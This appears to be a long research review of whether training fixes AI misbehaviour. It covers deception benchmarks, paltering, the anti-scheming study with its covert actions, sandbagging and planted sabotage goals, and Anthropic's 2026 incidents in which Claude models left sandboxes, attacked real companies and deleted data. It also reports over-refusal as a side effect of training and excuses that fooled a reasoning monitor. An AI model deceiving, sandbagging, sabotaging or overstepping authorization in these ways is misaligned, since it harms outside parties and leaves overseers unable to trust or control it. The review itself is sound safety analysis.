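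The deception method trains on cases where possible rules disagree. A model trained to ignore pressure might learn to contradict or ignore anything added to a question, so the agent wrote pairs of prompts that were identical except for one planted statement. The statement was false in one prompt, such as the claim that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and true in the other. The example answers corrected the false statement but accepted the true one and carried on. Other examples added a harmless formatting request that the model had to follow. A model that always contradicted the added text would get one prompt in each pair wrong, whereas the rule "say what you believe" fits both. Just over half of all the methods in the study used matched pairs of some kind, but the researchers didn't test how much the pairs contributed.

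The Petri audits, scored from 1 (safest) to 10, give some indication of how well each fix worked outside the tests that guided it. In three-turn conversations, the deception score fell from 7.5 to 5.7, about 28% of the way to a perfect score, although the same method had closed 82% of the gap on the MASK tests. For prompt injection, the score fell from 8.7 to 2.1, about 86% of the way. The audits are a harder test because they focus on the worst moment in a conversation, but the deception fix still lost more of its effect outside its guiding tests than the prompt injection fix did.

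A deception method from the middle of the rankings scored 5.4 in the audit, no worse than the top-ranked method. The final stage of optimization may have improved only the scores used to guide it. Chen and colleagues leave this question open because they audited only four methods for each of two failures.

Selection probably also inflated the main figures. For most failures, the agents tried roughly 150 methods or more, so chance probably raised the leaders' scores on the guiding tests. The researchers then used the hidden test to decide which leading method to audit and try on larger models, so chance may have raised that method's hidden score too. Only the audits played no part in the choice. The second problem doesn't affect the result on all ten hidden tests, because the methods in that result were chosen by their rank on the guiding tests alone.

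The training also made the models worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and the reward hacking model lost 10 points on grade-school maths. The researchers rejected a method only if the drop was statistically clear, which at these sample sizes meant more than about 11 to 13 points.

These target models had only 2 to 7 billion parameters. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, close to the released model's 72%. This suggests the approach can work on larger models, but the same audit had also guided the search for training data. The researchers didn't test whether any of the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which can reward the exploits that earlier training discouraged.

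### Whether fixing one failure worsens another

In the main experiments, each search measured only one failure, so a method that reduced deception could have increased sycophancy without affecting its score. Chen and colleagues looked for such trade-offs by running two more searches, on open models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters, and scoring ten kinds of unsafe behaviour together in Petri audits.

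All ten improved in both models. Small trade-offs were common. In the 32-billion-parameter search, for example, 135 of 340 trained versions became more willing to give harmful help. But that search produced only two statistically clear declines in any of the ten, and the other search produced none.

The larger problem was excessive refusal, which was not among the ten. The highest-scoring version of the smaller model scored 48.0 on the combined measure, more than double the 21.6 of the best version the researchers accepted, but they rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. Excessive refusal accounted for 69 of the 73 rejections in that search.

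This is good evidence that a model can improve on many failures together when the developer measures all of them, but it is less reassuring about failures that nobody measures. The combined score did not penalize refusing harmless requests, and the search repeatedly moved toward more of these refusals. The researchers prevented this only because they had expected it and set a limit in advance.

### From false statements to misleading ones

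Training a model to be honest may move the exploitation elsewhere, because a model can mislead people without saying anything false. If developers penalize a coding agent for reporting "all ten tests passed" when it ran only two, it could report the two results accurately and say that it didn't run the other eight. It could also mislead them by saying "every test I ran passed" or by saying vaguely that the tests look good. A monitor that only checks for false statements would accept all three answers.

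MASK's standard score has this limitation. Ren and colleagues count a lie when a model under pressure contradicts the belief it stated earlier. They record evasive answers separately and deliberately leave out deception by omission. For example, a model might know that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% but be pressured by a prompt to deny it. Answering "It was below 5%" would count as a lie, but "Some people say it was below 5%" would count as giving no clear answer.

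Here is how a shift to evasion could look in 100 such cases:

| | Lies | Evasive answers | Honest answers | Score (100 minus lies) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| After training | 10 | 70 | 20 | 90 |

The score rises by 40 points although the model is no more forthcoming than before. A researcher could spot this by reporting all three columns, but none of them would show misleading true statements separately.

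This limits what the deception result can show about whether exploitation moves elsewhere. Chen and colleagues told their agents that refusing and hedging could not raise a score, which should have discouraged the simplest evasion. The winning method also trained the model to correct false claims, not just avoid repeating them. Neither precaution rules out a shift towards true statements that leave out important information.

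Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured such statements, which they call paltering, directly in *Machine Bullshit*. An example is telling an investor that a fund has historically had strong returns without mentioning its high risks. They compared language models before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded user satisfaction, in a simulated shop where an assistant knew more about the products than the customer did. Paltering rose by 57.8%. Its estimated harm to the customer's eventual choice nearly doubled, and it replaced unsupported claims as the most damaging of the four kinds of misleading language studied.

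The experiment shows that a reward for pleasing people can reinforce both false claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. When a product lacked the feature a customer wanted, the assistant claimed the product had it 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% afterwards. The experiment doesn't show a move from lies to paltering, because false claims also increased and training didn't penalize them. A penalty on only the false claims would leave the reward for paltering in place.

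Paltering is also harder to penalize. A monitor can check false product claims against a list of features, but detecting paltering requires a judgment about what the customer needed to know. When Liang and colleagues asked people to label misleading language, the participants agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance. A model acting as judge matched the majority label in 70% to 90% of cases.

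*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) provides the nearest evidence on training against lies. Its sample answers from a model trained with a lie detector include a partial truth and an evasive denial, and the detector rated both as very unlikely to be lies. A few samples can't establish how often this happens or whether the training caused it.

Models that are more dishonest in one way aren't necessarily more dishonest in another, either. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) compared how often nine models only pretended to comply with requests and how often they lied on MASK. The correlation was −0.27 and not statistically significant. With nine models, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.67 in either direction to be significant, so the two behaviors could still be moderately related.

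No study seems to have directly tested whether penalizing false statements makes misleading true ones more common. Such a test would start with a model that already makes both kinds of statement, penalize only the false ones, and count false, misleading, evasive and candid answers before and after. It should also measure what readers believe after reading the answers. If readers of the coding agent's reports still wrongly believe that all ten tests passed, the penalty has changed the agent's wording without achieving the rule's purpose.

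## Whether good behaviour depends on the model's belief about being tested

A model that stops deceiving people in tests may have become more honest, or it may have learned to recognize tests of honesty. In the second case, it is like the vase robot following the rule "no vases when the supervisor will notice".

Balesni, Schoen and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of both in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a collaboration between OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research. They wanted to know whether training can prevent scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developers don't share. Current models don't scheme in any sustained way, so the researchers instead measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task.

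### Training against one kind of covert action

The researchers wrote a spec, at most a page long, that prohibited covert actions and strategic deception. It required the model to refuse a task and alert someone if it couldn't comply, and it ruled out excuses such as serving the greater good.

They taught this spec to OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini through deliberative alignment. Marius Hobbhahn, one of the researchers, describes the steps in his talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?* The models first attempted the training tasks with the spec in their prompts. The researchers kept the attempts in which a model both behaved well and reasoned from the spec, then fine-tuned the models on these attempts with the spec removed. Finally, they used reinforcement learning that scored only the models' actions, not their reasoning.

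In all the main training tasks, the model could finish only by secretly breaking a rule, and the right response was to refuse and report the problem. A model that refused everything would also have scored perfectly, so the researchers added almost identical tasks in which the model could resolve the conflict honestly.

They then tested the models on 26 evaluations covering a much wider range of misconduct, including sabotage, reward hacking, misrepresenting facts and sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), different researchers built these evaluations independently, using different methods.

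| | o3 before | o3 after | o4-mini before | o4-mini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions | 13% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Stated evaluation awareness | 2.3% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

Covert actions fell by about 97% in both models. People read the reasoning behind every suspected case and counted it only if the model clearly meant to deceive. Hobbhahn estimates that a looser standard would roughly double all the rates, which would leave the proportional drop about the same.

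This is a much broader improvement than Anthropic got from training on near-copies of its blackmail test. But the models also learned written principles, so the result doesn't show what a penalty for one covert action would achieve by itself.

After training, the models usually cited the spec when they declined to deceive. In the few remaining failures, they sometimes ignored the spec or cited it and lied anyway. In rare cases, a model invented a principle that required it to lie, which is more extreme than the policy misuse that Li and colleagues measured.

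The improvement was smaller in conversations based on ordinary use of ChatGPT, including situations where a model might falsely claim to have fixed a user's code. Training reduced deception there from 31.4% to 14.2%, a drop of 55%. OpenAI measured this differently, so the two drops aren't directly comparable. OpenAI doesn't fully understand the difference, but suggests that evaluation awareness may be one reason. If a model is honest partly because it recognizes tests, its honesty should improve less in conversations that don't look like tests.

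### How much of the drop could evaluation awareness explain?

The researchers counted a model as aware of a test only if it clearly wrote something like "I'm being tested for honesty" in its chain of thought. They excluded vaguer remarks, such as a comment that the situation might be a simulation.

These counts limit how much of the drop in covert actions stated awareness of testing could explain. If every trained o3 run that mentioned a test would otherwise have ended in a covert action, stated awareness would account for 4.5 points of o3's 12.6-point drop, or 36%. Under the same extreme assumption, it would account for 5.5 points of o4-mini's 8.4-point drop, or 65%.

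The true share is probably much smaller, because recognizing a test doesn't reliably prevent a covert action. The researchers measured the effect of this recognition by editing the models' reasoning. In one experiment, they removed remarks about a test and had the model continue until they had a version with none left. The rate of covert actions rose from 13% to 24%. In the opposite experiment, they inserted such remarks into reasoning that had none, and the rate fell from 24% to 18%.

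These experiments are better evidence of cause than a comparison of aware and unaware runs because they edit the reasoning within the same scenario. In a comparison of runs, awareness could go along with good behaviour without causing it, since models might mention tests mostly in scenarios that are easy to handle honestly. The experiments show that thinking about a test makes covert actions less likely, but a model with an inserted thought about a test still took three-quarters as many covert actions as before.

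In the editing experiments, removing remarks about being tested raised the rate of covert actions by 11 points. If removing them had the same effect on the 4.5% of trained o3 runs that mentioned a test, o3's overall rate would rise by only about half a point. The increase for o4-mini would be about 0.6 points. Stated awareness would then explain only a small part of the drop in either model's rate. This calculation may be wrong because it assumes that the trained models respond to thoughts about testing in the same way as the models in the editing experiments. Training could have taught them to be especially careful after noticing a test.

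A bigger uncertainty is that a model may recognize a test without writing anything about it, and the researchers could edit only the written reasoning. More than 90% of the drop could therefore reflect more honest conduct, unstated recognition of tests, or both, and the editing experiments can't separate them. Anthropic's experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 come closer to separating them because they suppressed signs of test recognition in the model's internal activity.

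Models can also become more aware of tests without being trained against deception. In an experimental OpenAI model with no safety training, stated awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during a long period of reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities. In some environments, the model searched its files for the grading program before considering the task. Hobbhahn speculates that some training environments had accidentally exposed their graders.

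Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 54% of cases by the study's strictest measure. The kind of limit I calculated for o3 rules out nothing when more than half of a model's runs mention a test.

### Hidden goals and further training

The researchers also tested whether the training would work on a model that already had a bad goal. They trained a version of o4-mini to secretly sabotage GPT-5, which they then knew only by name. The model took resources from GPT-5 and set unreasonably strict safety requirements for it so that nobody could deploy it. The researchers then gave this model the same anti-scheming training.

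The model became less likely to sabotage GPT-5, and when it did, it was more likely to do so openly. In one case, it announced the sabotage beforehand and then emailed people about it. Open sabotage is easier to stop, but a model that announces its sabotage has learned the rule against secrecy better than the reason for that rule. The researchers still found situations in which the model sabotaged GPT-5 covertly.

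Bronson Schoen, another of the researchers, points out that in this experiment they used the same kind of training to give the model its goal and to remove it, so a goal that came from somewhere else might be harder to remove. They also hadn't trained the model to resist correction.

Further training weakened the improvement only slightly. The researchers trained the corrected o4-mini on coding with reinforcement learning, using over 100 times as much computing power as the anti-scheming training. Covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the original rate of nearly 9%. The share of runs that cited the spec fell from 81.5% to 65.8%. In some of the new failures, the model acknowledged that covert actions were bad but decided that finishing the task mattered more.

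One sandbagging test shows how a model trying to pass can fail by misjudging what the evaluators want. The corrected model never sandbagged in 600 attempts, but after the coding training it did so 14 times. It often reasoned that the evaluators wanted a low score and deliberately gave wrong answers. Axel Højmark, who posted this analysis in a discussion of the study, says the team left it out of the paper because they hadn't checked it thoroughly enough.

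A model can also reason this way and give the right answer. Before its coding training, the corrected model took a survey about seeking power and wrote, "The survey aim is to show whether I'm safe. I want to pass." It then leaned towards the options that gave it the least power. A developer who read only the answers would have thought the model had no interest in power.

### From staged pressure to real misconduct

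Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, raised a different concern in the discussion of Balesni and colleagues' study. Most of its tests put pressure on a model, for example by giving it a goal that it can reach only through deception. A correction could carry over from one such prompt to another without affecting a model that misbehaves without such pressure.

This objection would hold even if the models never noticed any test. Learning how to respond to a conflict in a prompt may be different from learning to give up a goal the model already has.

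Roger thought the GPT-5 experiment partly answered his objection, because the sabotage came from the model's training rather than from pressure in the prompt. He had expected the correction to carry over less than it did. He suggested that the return of sandbagging might fit his concern, since that test gave the model no goal, but he thought the same explanation would have poorly predicted the study's other results.

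Schoen largely agreed that the method is limited. He called covert actions "a very easy subset" of scheming, so the study could show that a method fails but not that it would work on a real schemer. Showing a model a long spec about scheming while it writes its own training examples may also reveal that the tasks are tests. He expects developers to add to the spec after each new failure while models get better at recognizing tests, so that measured misconduct falls to zero whether or not anyone has fixed the underlying fault.

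Hobbhahn describes how reinforcement learning could produce a schemer. If cheating is the best way to score well on a task, and a second grader deducts points for dishonesty, enough training will favour cheating that the second grader can't detect. An imperfect monitor creates the same incentive in the coding case. Removing the loophole would remove this incentive, because the task would no longer reward the exploit.

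### Four tests that reached real systems

In 2026, several Claude models caused real harm during tests that were supposed to run in isolation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems.

The models had to find secret information on a fictional target in hacking exercises. According to their prompts, they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. The prompts also didn't specify which systems they were allowed to attack. The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products.

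| Model | What happened |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside machines installed, then entered a security company's database |
| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organization's system, then stopped after recognizing a real company |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, and deleted some of its data |
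| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside system after it had tried and failed to end the exercise |

Anthropic believes that all 15 machines belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for threats. It found no sign that the models pursued goals beyond their exercises, worked with other agents or hid what they had done. In that respect, the incidents look more like reward hacking than scheming. The models kept trying to finish a task after the intended method had failed, and harmed other people in doing so.

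In July, Anthropic attributed the first three incidents mostly to the faulty setup, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. In September, it concluded that it shouldn't have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

### Biased reasoning

Anthropic says a model shows "biased reasoning" when it interprets evidence selectively in ways that justify what it is doing. Anthropic found the clearest case in Mythos 5, which repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation despite much evidence to the contrary.

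To check whether Mythos 5 could understand the evidence that the system was real, Anthropic showed each result from the run in isolation to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly recognized such signs in only 1% of its actions. It treated the results as part of a simulation in 72% and didn't address whether the system was real in the other 27%.

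The bias is somewhat smaller than the gap between 79% and 1% suggests, because Anthropic asked the separate copies directly whether each result looked real, while the original model had to raise the question itself. The 72% is better evidence of the bias, because in those cases the model did take a position and usually took the wrong one.

The model's answers also changed during the run. Anthropic paused copies of the run at many points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. Soon after the model decided to publish the package, it acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published, it almost never did. When Anthropic described the question as a private note that no operator would read, the model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers, compared with 13% otherwise. This suggests that its answers depended partly on who would see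 them.

Stronger evidence that the target was real changed Mythos 5's statements more than its actions. Adding signs of a real system just before it committed to its plan raised the share of replays in which it mentioned that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still took actions outside its sandbox, the closed environment for the exercise, in about 45% of replays. Only a message stating outright that the system was on the public internet made it abandon the original plan in every replay. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of replays.

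Anthropic's tools for reading a model's internal activity gave weaker evidence. In 19% of the actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, one tool produced a description suggesting that the surroundings were real. The tool can produce false descriptions, so Anthropic doesn't treat this as proof that the model knew they were real.

It may not matter much whether Mythos 5 believed its excuse that the systems weren't real or only wrote it. Either way, a rule against harming real systems had little effect once the model could make that excuse.

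The excuse also worked on a monitor that reads a model's reasoning as well as its actions. When Anthropic gave it the transcript with the reasoning included, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. A developer who used such a monitor to assign penalties could train a model to write better excuses, since attempts with convincing excuses would keep their full reward. Anthropic did not observe this effect, because it tested the monitor only as a way to detect misconduct.

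### Clues about authorization

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that it recognized as real, so it did not need to believe it was in a simulation. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the company's website and the name was nearly the same. In replays of key moments, it questioned whether it had permission only 1.5% of the time.

Anthropic replayed the attack with different information added:

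| Information added | Interacted with the company's system | Did more than read from it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| A record showing a long-established business | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real had almost no effect on Opus 4.7's behaviour, since the model already believed that, but evidence that it lacked authorization had a large effect. This suggests that the model had learned a rule against unauthorized attacks but seldom checked whether the rule applied. When Anthropic asked the model whether it had authorization, it said yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had granted it, the model conceded every time that it had no authorization covering a real company's system.

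Mythos 5 also responded to a reminder about which systems it could touch. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the incidents with Opus 4.7 and an internal research model. A developer who tests a rule by stating it just before the model acts could therefore overestimate how well the model will follow it over a run of many hours.

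Two of the models might have stopped if they'd had an acceptable way to fail. The early Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the exercise eight times, but the command didn't work. The internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down automatically. It had no option to end the task without penalty, and it went looking for another target. When Anthropic later replayed that moment with instructions saying the model could end a broken task without penalty, it always did so within four turns.

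### Better conduct, or a better reason to believe the excuse?

Anthropic simulated parts of the incidents and tested eight models. In one scenario, the only solution to a hacking exercise lay outside the permitted systems. In another, a model doing ordinary coding work could finish only by getting out of its sandbox.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox during coding work |
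|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic emphasizes that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5. That is true in both scenarios, but in the hacking exercise they did no better than the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Mythos 5 did unusually badly, so comparing the later models with it overstates their improvement. Anthropic also warns against reading too much into the exact ranking, because the AI model that ran the scenarios adapted them to provoke misconduct.

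In every run where Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action, it had first stated that its environment was simulated. Mythos 5 usually did the same, but in 24% of its harmful runs it accepted that the systems were real and claimed that the people it met were bots or actors.

The later models were right that these environments were simulated. Correctly inferring from clumsy, machine-written messages that nobody could be harmed is different from dismissing evidence of a real company. If the models acted harmfully because they made that correct inference, their actions may be weak evidence of what they would do to real people. But the models in the original incidents were also sure they were attacking permitted targets when they were not.

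Let s be the chance that a model decides its environment is fake, and h the chance that it then takes a severely harmful action. If it never takes one otherwise, its rate of harmful actions is

s × h

Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 60% of runs (s = 0.6) and exploits a loophole in 55% of those (h = 0.55), so it does both in 33% of runs. In a more convincing environment, s might fall to 0.1 and that rate to 5.5%, even though the model hadn't changed. If an impossible task made the model look for signs of a test, s could rise to 0.9 and the rate to about 50%. A fall in h would be better evidence of improved conduct, because the model would be exploiting loopholes less often even when it suspected a test.

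Anthropic reports that the later models were less likely than Mythos 5 to conclude that they were in a simulation, and less likely to take severe actions when they did. This supports the view that their conduct improved, but they still acted on that belief often enough to produce rates above 30%.

Replays of the original incidents avoid part of this problem because the evidence in their transcripts came from the real internet. Anthropic had each model take over just before a harmful step and recorded whether it went ahead. Mythos 5.1 held back about 85% of the time in the Mythos 5 transcript, 75% in the internal research model's and 82% in Opus 4.7's. Opus 5 always held back in the Mythos 5 transcript, about half the time in Opus 4.7's, and almost never in the internal research model's. These replays covered only one turn and started from another model's choices, but they suggest that the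 improvement is real in Mythos 5.1 and much less dependable in Opus 5.

I think the evidence suggests that the model behaves better, though its behaviour still depends on what it believes about its surroundings. This is an improvement over Mythos 5, whose stated beliefs shifted with the evidence while its actions mostly didn't. But a developer can't rely on this improvement when a model has a strong incentive to reach a convenient conclusion about its surroundings.

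### Training models to accept failure

Anthropic looked for the source of biased reasoning in Mythos 5's training and found no single cause, but it did find milder forms of that reasoning. Classifiers flagged between 1.7% and 3.4% of training episodes, depending on the stage. In 42% of the flagged episodes, the model decided it could ignore an instruction because the tests wouldn't check it. In another 13%, it argued that a shortcut was within the letter of the rules.

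These episodes didn't become more frequent during training, so Anthropic concluded that the training probably wasn't rewarding them consistently. But a stable rate doesn't show that they were harmless, since a model could learn to apply the same excuses to more serious acts.

In about 0.025% of episodes, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest behaviour by saying that a website or application was simulated. Most of these episodes came from faulty tasks whose intended solution wasn't available. The model was right that the websites were fake, so the training gave it practice in using a true claim to excuse bad behaviour. Anthropic suggests that models may tend to assume they are in a simulation because so much of their training takes place in one.

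Anthropic had also developed training environments that teach a model to respect boundaries. For example, an environment might add a legitimate obstacle that makes an ordinary task impossible. The model earns the reward only if it accepts failure and doesn't try to get around the obstacle. In the coding case, this would be like giving full marks to an agent that says it can't fix the bug. Penalizing overwritten tests discourages one exploit, but rewarding an honest report of failure also gives the model a better option when it is stuck.

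The company trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few of these environments and another without them. It suspected that the environments made the model lazy, and its employees found the version without them much more usable, so it released that one. It now says that leaving them out was a mistake.

In a later experiment, Anthropic went back to a version of the model from midway through reinforcement learning and continued its training with a wider set of these environments. It then scored biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios that it had not used for training, on a scale where 1 is best and 10 is worst:

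| Model | Average biased reasoning score |
|---|---|
| Midway through reinforcement learning | About 5.2 |
| Released Mythos 5 | About 4.1 |
| Continued with more alignment environments | About 2.8 |

The score fell by 1.1 points in the released model and by 2.4 points with the extra environments, so the extra environments seem to have more than doubled the improvement. This is encouraging evidence that lessons about accepting failure can carry over to new situations, but it comes from a single comparison between two training runs. When Anthropic removed the original environments, it also added a penalty for asking unnecessary questions. If the two runs also differed in that penalty, part of the gap could come from teaching the released model not to check with its users.

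Less biased reasoning doesn't necessarily mean less harm, either. Mythos 5.1 averaged only about 1.6 on this measure, yet it took severely harmful actions in 33% of the simulated hacking exercises. Opus 4.6 had one of the worst scores for biased reasoning but took such actions in 21%. Mythos 5.1 may have scored low because it had good reasons to think the exercises were simulated, so a grader wouldn't count its reasoning as biased. If so, correcting biased reasoning wouldn't stop the model from treating a simulation as permission to do harm.

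Anthropic suspects that reward hacking contributed to the differences between its models. It tested this with a simplified simulation of the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. None of the eight Claude models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs. This suggests that learning exploits in faulty training tasks can lead to much more serious misconduct, which gives developers a reason to fix the tasks as well as penalize the exploits.

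### Newer models and outside checks

More recent Claude models have done much better in sandbox tests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes over 1,800 scenarios that Anthropic ran in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Most of the tasks were impossible to solve without leaving it. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) covers Siren, an Anthropic evaluation published two weeks later, in which the tasks were routine and the sandbox was again weak on purpose. Both reports give the share of scenarios in which a model used something outside its sandbox without permission:

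| Model | Help Net Security | Exame (Siren) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 25.8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 12.7% |
| Claude 5.5 models | 3.3% (Opus), 5.1% (Sonnet) | 0.6% to 1.6% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 0.6% to 1.6% |

The rates for Mythos 5.1 show the risk of relying on any one test. The model never tried to leave its sandbox in Anthropic's September simulation, but it misused outside resources in 21% and 12.7% of scenarios in these later tests. The tests define misconduct somewhat differently, and the later scenarios left useful material within the model's reach. Even so, a developer who had seen only the September result would have thought the problem was gone.

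The latest results are also hard to interpret, because stated suspicions of being evaluated appeared more often in the outputs of Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted counterpart, Fable 5.2, than in those of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the two models' behaviour in real use harder to predict, according to Help Net Security.

Suspicion could raise or lower the rates of misbehaviour. In the anti-scheming study, models that thought about a test of their alignment took fewer covert actions. In the simulated hacking exercises, models took severely harmful actions only after deciding that something around them was fake. A model that thinks it is being tested on whether it stays inside the sandbox has a reason to stay. If it thinks that nothing around it is real, it could use that to justify leaving. Counting both thoughts as evaluation awareness would hide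 this difference. Researchers could insert and remove each thought separately, as the anti-scheming study did with remarks about tests, and see how Mythos 5.2's behaviour changes.

Exame reports that stating the rules of the sandbox also reduced the models' attempts to leave it. This fits Opus 4.7's response to clues about authorization. Some of the remaining misconduct may therefore come from models that don't work out for themselves what a boundary is for.

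Almost all of this evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models. In September, the company agreed to let METR investigate the four incidents, with access to transcripts and employees for at least eight weeks. No findings from that investigation appear to be public yet. METR has since published two other reports on Anthropic, but neither contains those findings. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's August report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. The other, a November report on AI research at Anthropic, is separate from the investigation of the incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

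An earlier METR review shows why outside access matters. In March 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misconduct by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, though not negligible. It recommended a deeper study of evaluation awareness, and said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. An early version of the model had entered an outside organization's system in January, but Anthropic didn't discover this until August. METR's statement was still accurate, because this happened in a test and not in public use. But the absence of known incidents is reassuring only if incidents are likely to be detected. When Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents in July, neither of the two affected organizations it had reached had noticed anything.
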